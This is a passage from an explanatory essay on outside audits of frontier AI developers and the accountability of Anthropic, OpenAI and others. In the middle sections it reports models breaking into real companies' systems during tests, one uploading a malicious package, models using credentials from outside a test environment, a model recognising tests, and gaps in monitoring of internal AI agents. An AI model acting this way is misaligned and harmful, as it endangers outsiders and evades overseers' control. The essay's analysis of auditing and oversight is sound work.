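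Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that its goal is to make outside audits of frontier AI "effective and universal". AVERI is a think tank and doesn't aim to sell audits to large companies. It had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Its funders include non-executive employees of AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business that could benefit from wider auditing.

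Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies as well as individual models. A model can pass every test and still be dangerous if the company can't prevent its theft or if managers ignore their safety staff. They propose that all frontier developers start with the lowest of four levels of audit, which matches the best current practice. The leading companies would soon move to the second level, where auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them.

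To protect their independence, auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. A new body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as an American board oversees the firms that audit public companies. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a version without sensitive details.

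These measures would fix only some of New York's problems. A body that disciplines auditors doesn't punish a developer whose audit goes badly. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers, investors and government buyers will pressure such a developer. This could work if many of them demand audits and turn down companies that do badly, but a developer with plenty of other customers could ignore them.

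The levels could also mislead people. They measure how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, and a thorough audit could conclude that a company is dangerously careless. Someone who saw "Level 2" on a company's website might take it as a safety rating. Financial auditors have faced a similar misunderstanding for decades. Brundage and colleagues note that the public tends to think an audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance. Companies should therefore have to publish the auditor's conclusion next to the level.

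### When outsiders changed what companies did

Audits from outside academia often led to sanctions or changes, according to a review by Birhane and colleagues described in *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025). One example is the UK data protection regulator's fine on TikTok for misusing children's data. The regulator had the legal power to impose a penalty, which most people who test advanced models lack.

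Developers sometimes act on findings even when they face no penalty. METR (2026) spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several, some of which Anthropic later fixed. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had been using to monitor its internal AI agents. The same month, OpenAI said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

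This is better evidence against the charge of theatre than published safety plans are, because an outsider found a specific fault and the company changed something relevant to it. OpenAI might have made the change anyway, but METR's report at least lets other people ask whether OpenAI fixed the rest. Both companies had agreed to the reviews. A developer that expects embarrassing results can refuse one, so these cases don't show how a less willing company would respond.

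### Models that entered real systems

The incidents described earlier, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, were part of a wider problem. Anthropic had disclosed four incidents by 9 September 2026, and British government testers reported a separate one. In one of the four, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where other people could have installed it. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but it still judged their behaviour misaligned. It found no sign that they had tried to hide their actions.

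Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. Google's Gemini broke into three companies. The tests were supposed to show whether the models were dangerous, but they put outsiders at risk because the testers had not isolated the models properly. An auditor who examined only the models would have missed this fault, which supports the case for auditing a company's procedures too.

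It's hard to tell what these disclosures did to public trust. Americans were about as worried about AI in Quinnipiac's September poll as they had been in March, but worry about AI isn't the same as distrust of Anthropic, Meta or Google. Some people may also have trusted a company more for its openness while others trusted it less because of what it disclosed, and these changes could cancel out in an average. A pollster could separate these effects by describing the same incident to everyone and randomly varying whether the company or a journalist revealed it.

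The disclosures were arguably candid and should raise trust in what the companies say. Anthropic criticised its own models and admitted to poor operational security, which is unlikely to help it sell them. But the disclosures are weaker evidence of candour than if nobody else could have found out, because the owners of the affected systems might have traced the break-ins themselves, making silence risky.

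The other reading is that a company can admit a fault, get credit for its honesty and carry on as before. Anthropic had described the same faults in earlier system cards and released the models anyway. We have to look at what Anthropic did next to judge between these readings.

Later test results suggest an improvement in the kind of behaviour that had caused the trouble. Help Net Security reported that, in a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside that environment in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2. But Anthropic ran the tests, and some of the improvement may be limited to tests because Mythos 5.2 often identifies its situation as a possible test.

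### A dispute about Anthropic

Critics have directed the charge most sharply at Anthropic, the company that talks most about safety. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks co-founded, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and saying that it warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop commitments to pause development unilaterally. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

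According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from AI safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They may have signed for different reasons, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of which criticism is right. The point about the dropped commitments is the most useful for judging disclosures. If a company can withdraw a promise once it becomes hard to keep, outsiders shouldn't rely on it much, however sincerely the company made it.

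The statement and the candid reading of the incidents can both be right. We could trust Anthropic to report what its models did wrong but not to stop work on more powerful ones when it should, just as we could trust O'Neill's schoolteacher with one task but not another. Its good record of disclosure would be a reason to believe its incident reports, but only a weak reason to think its overall plan is safe.

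Amodei argues that people can steer AI progress but can't stop it. If that's right, a careful company that stopped alone would give up its influence and leave the work to others. This could justify staying in the race, but every company in it can make the same argument. Outsiders therefore need evidence that Anthropic's presence makes the others more careful, and its own safety tests can't provide that.

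On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. These steps go beyond disclosure because Anthropic gives up time and some sales.

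Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Even so, six weeks could be long enough to fix a serious security weakness. Anthropic could show that the delay was more than a gesture by letting an outside auditor examine its security before and after the delay and publish what changed.
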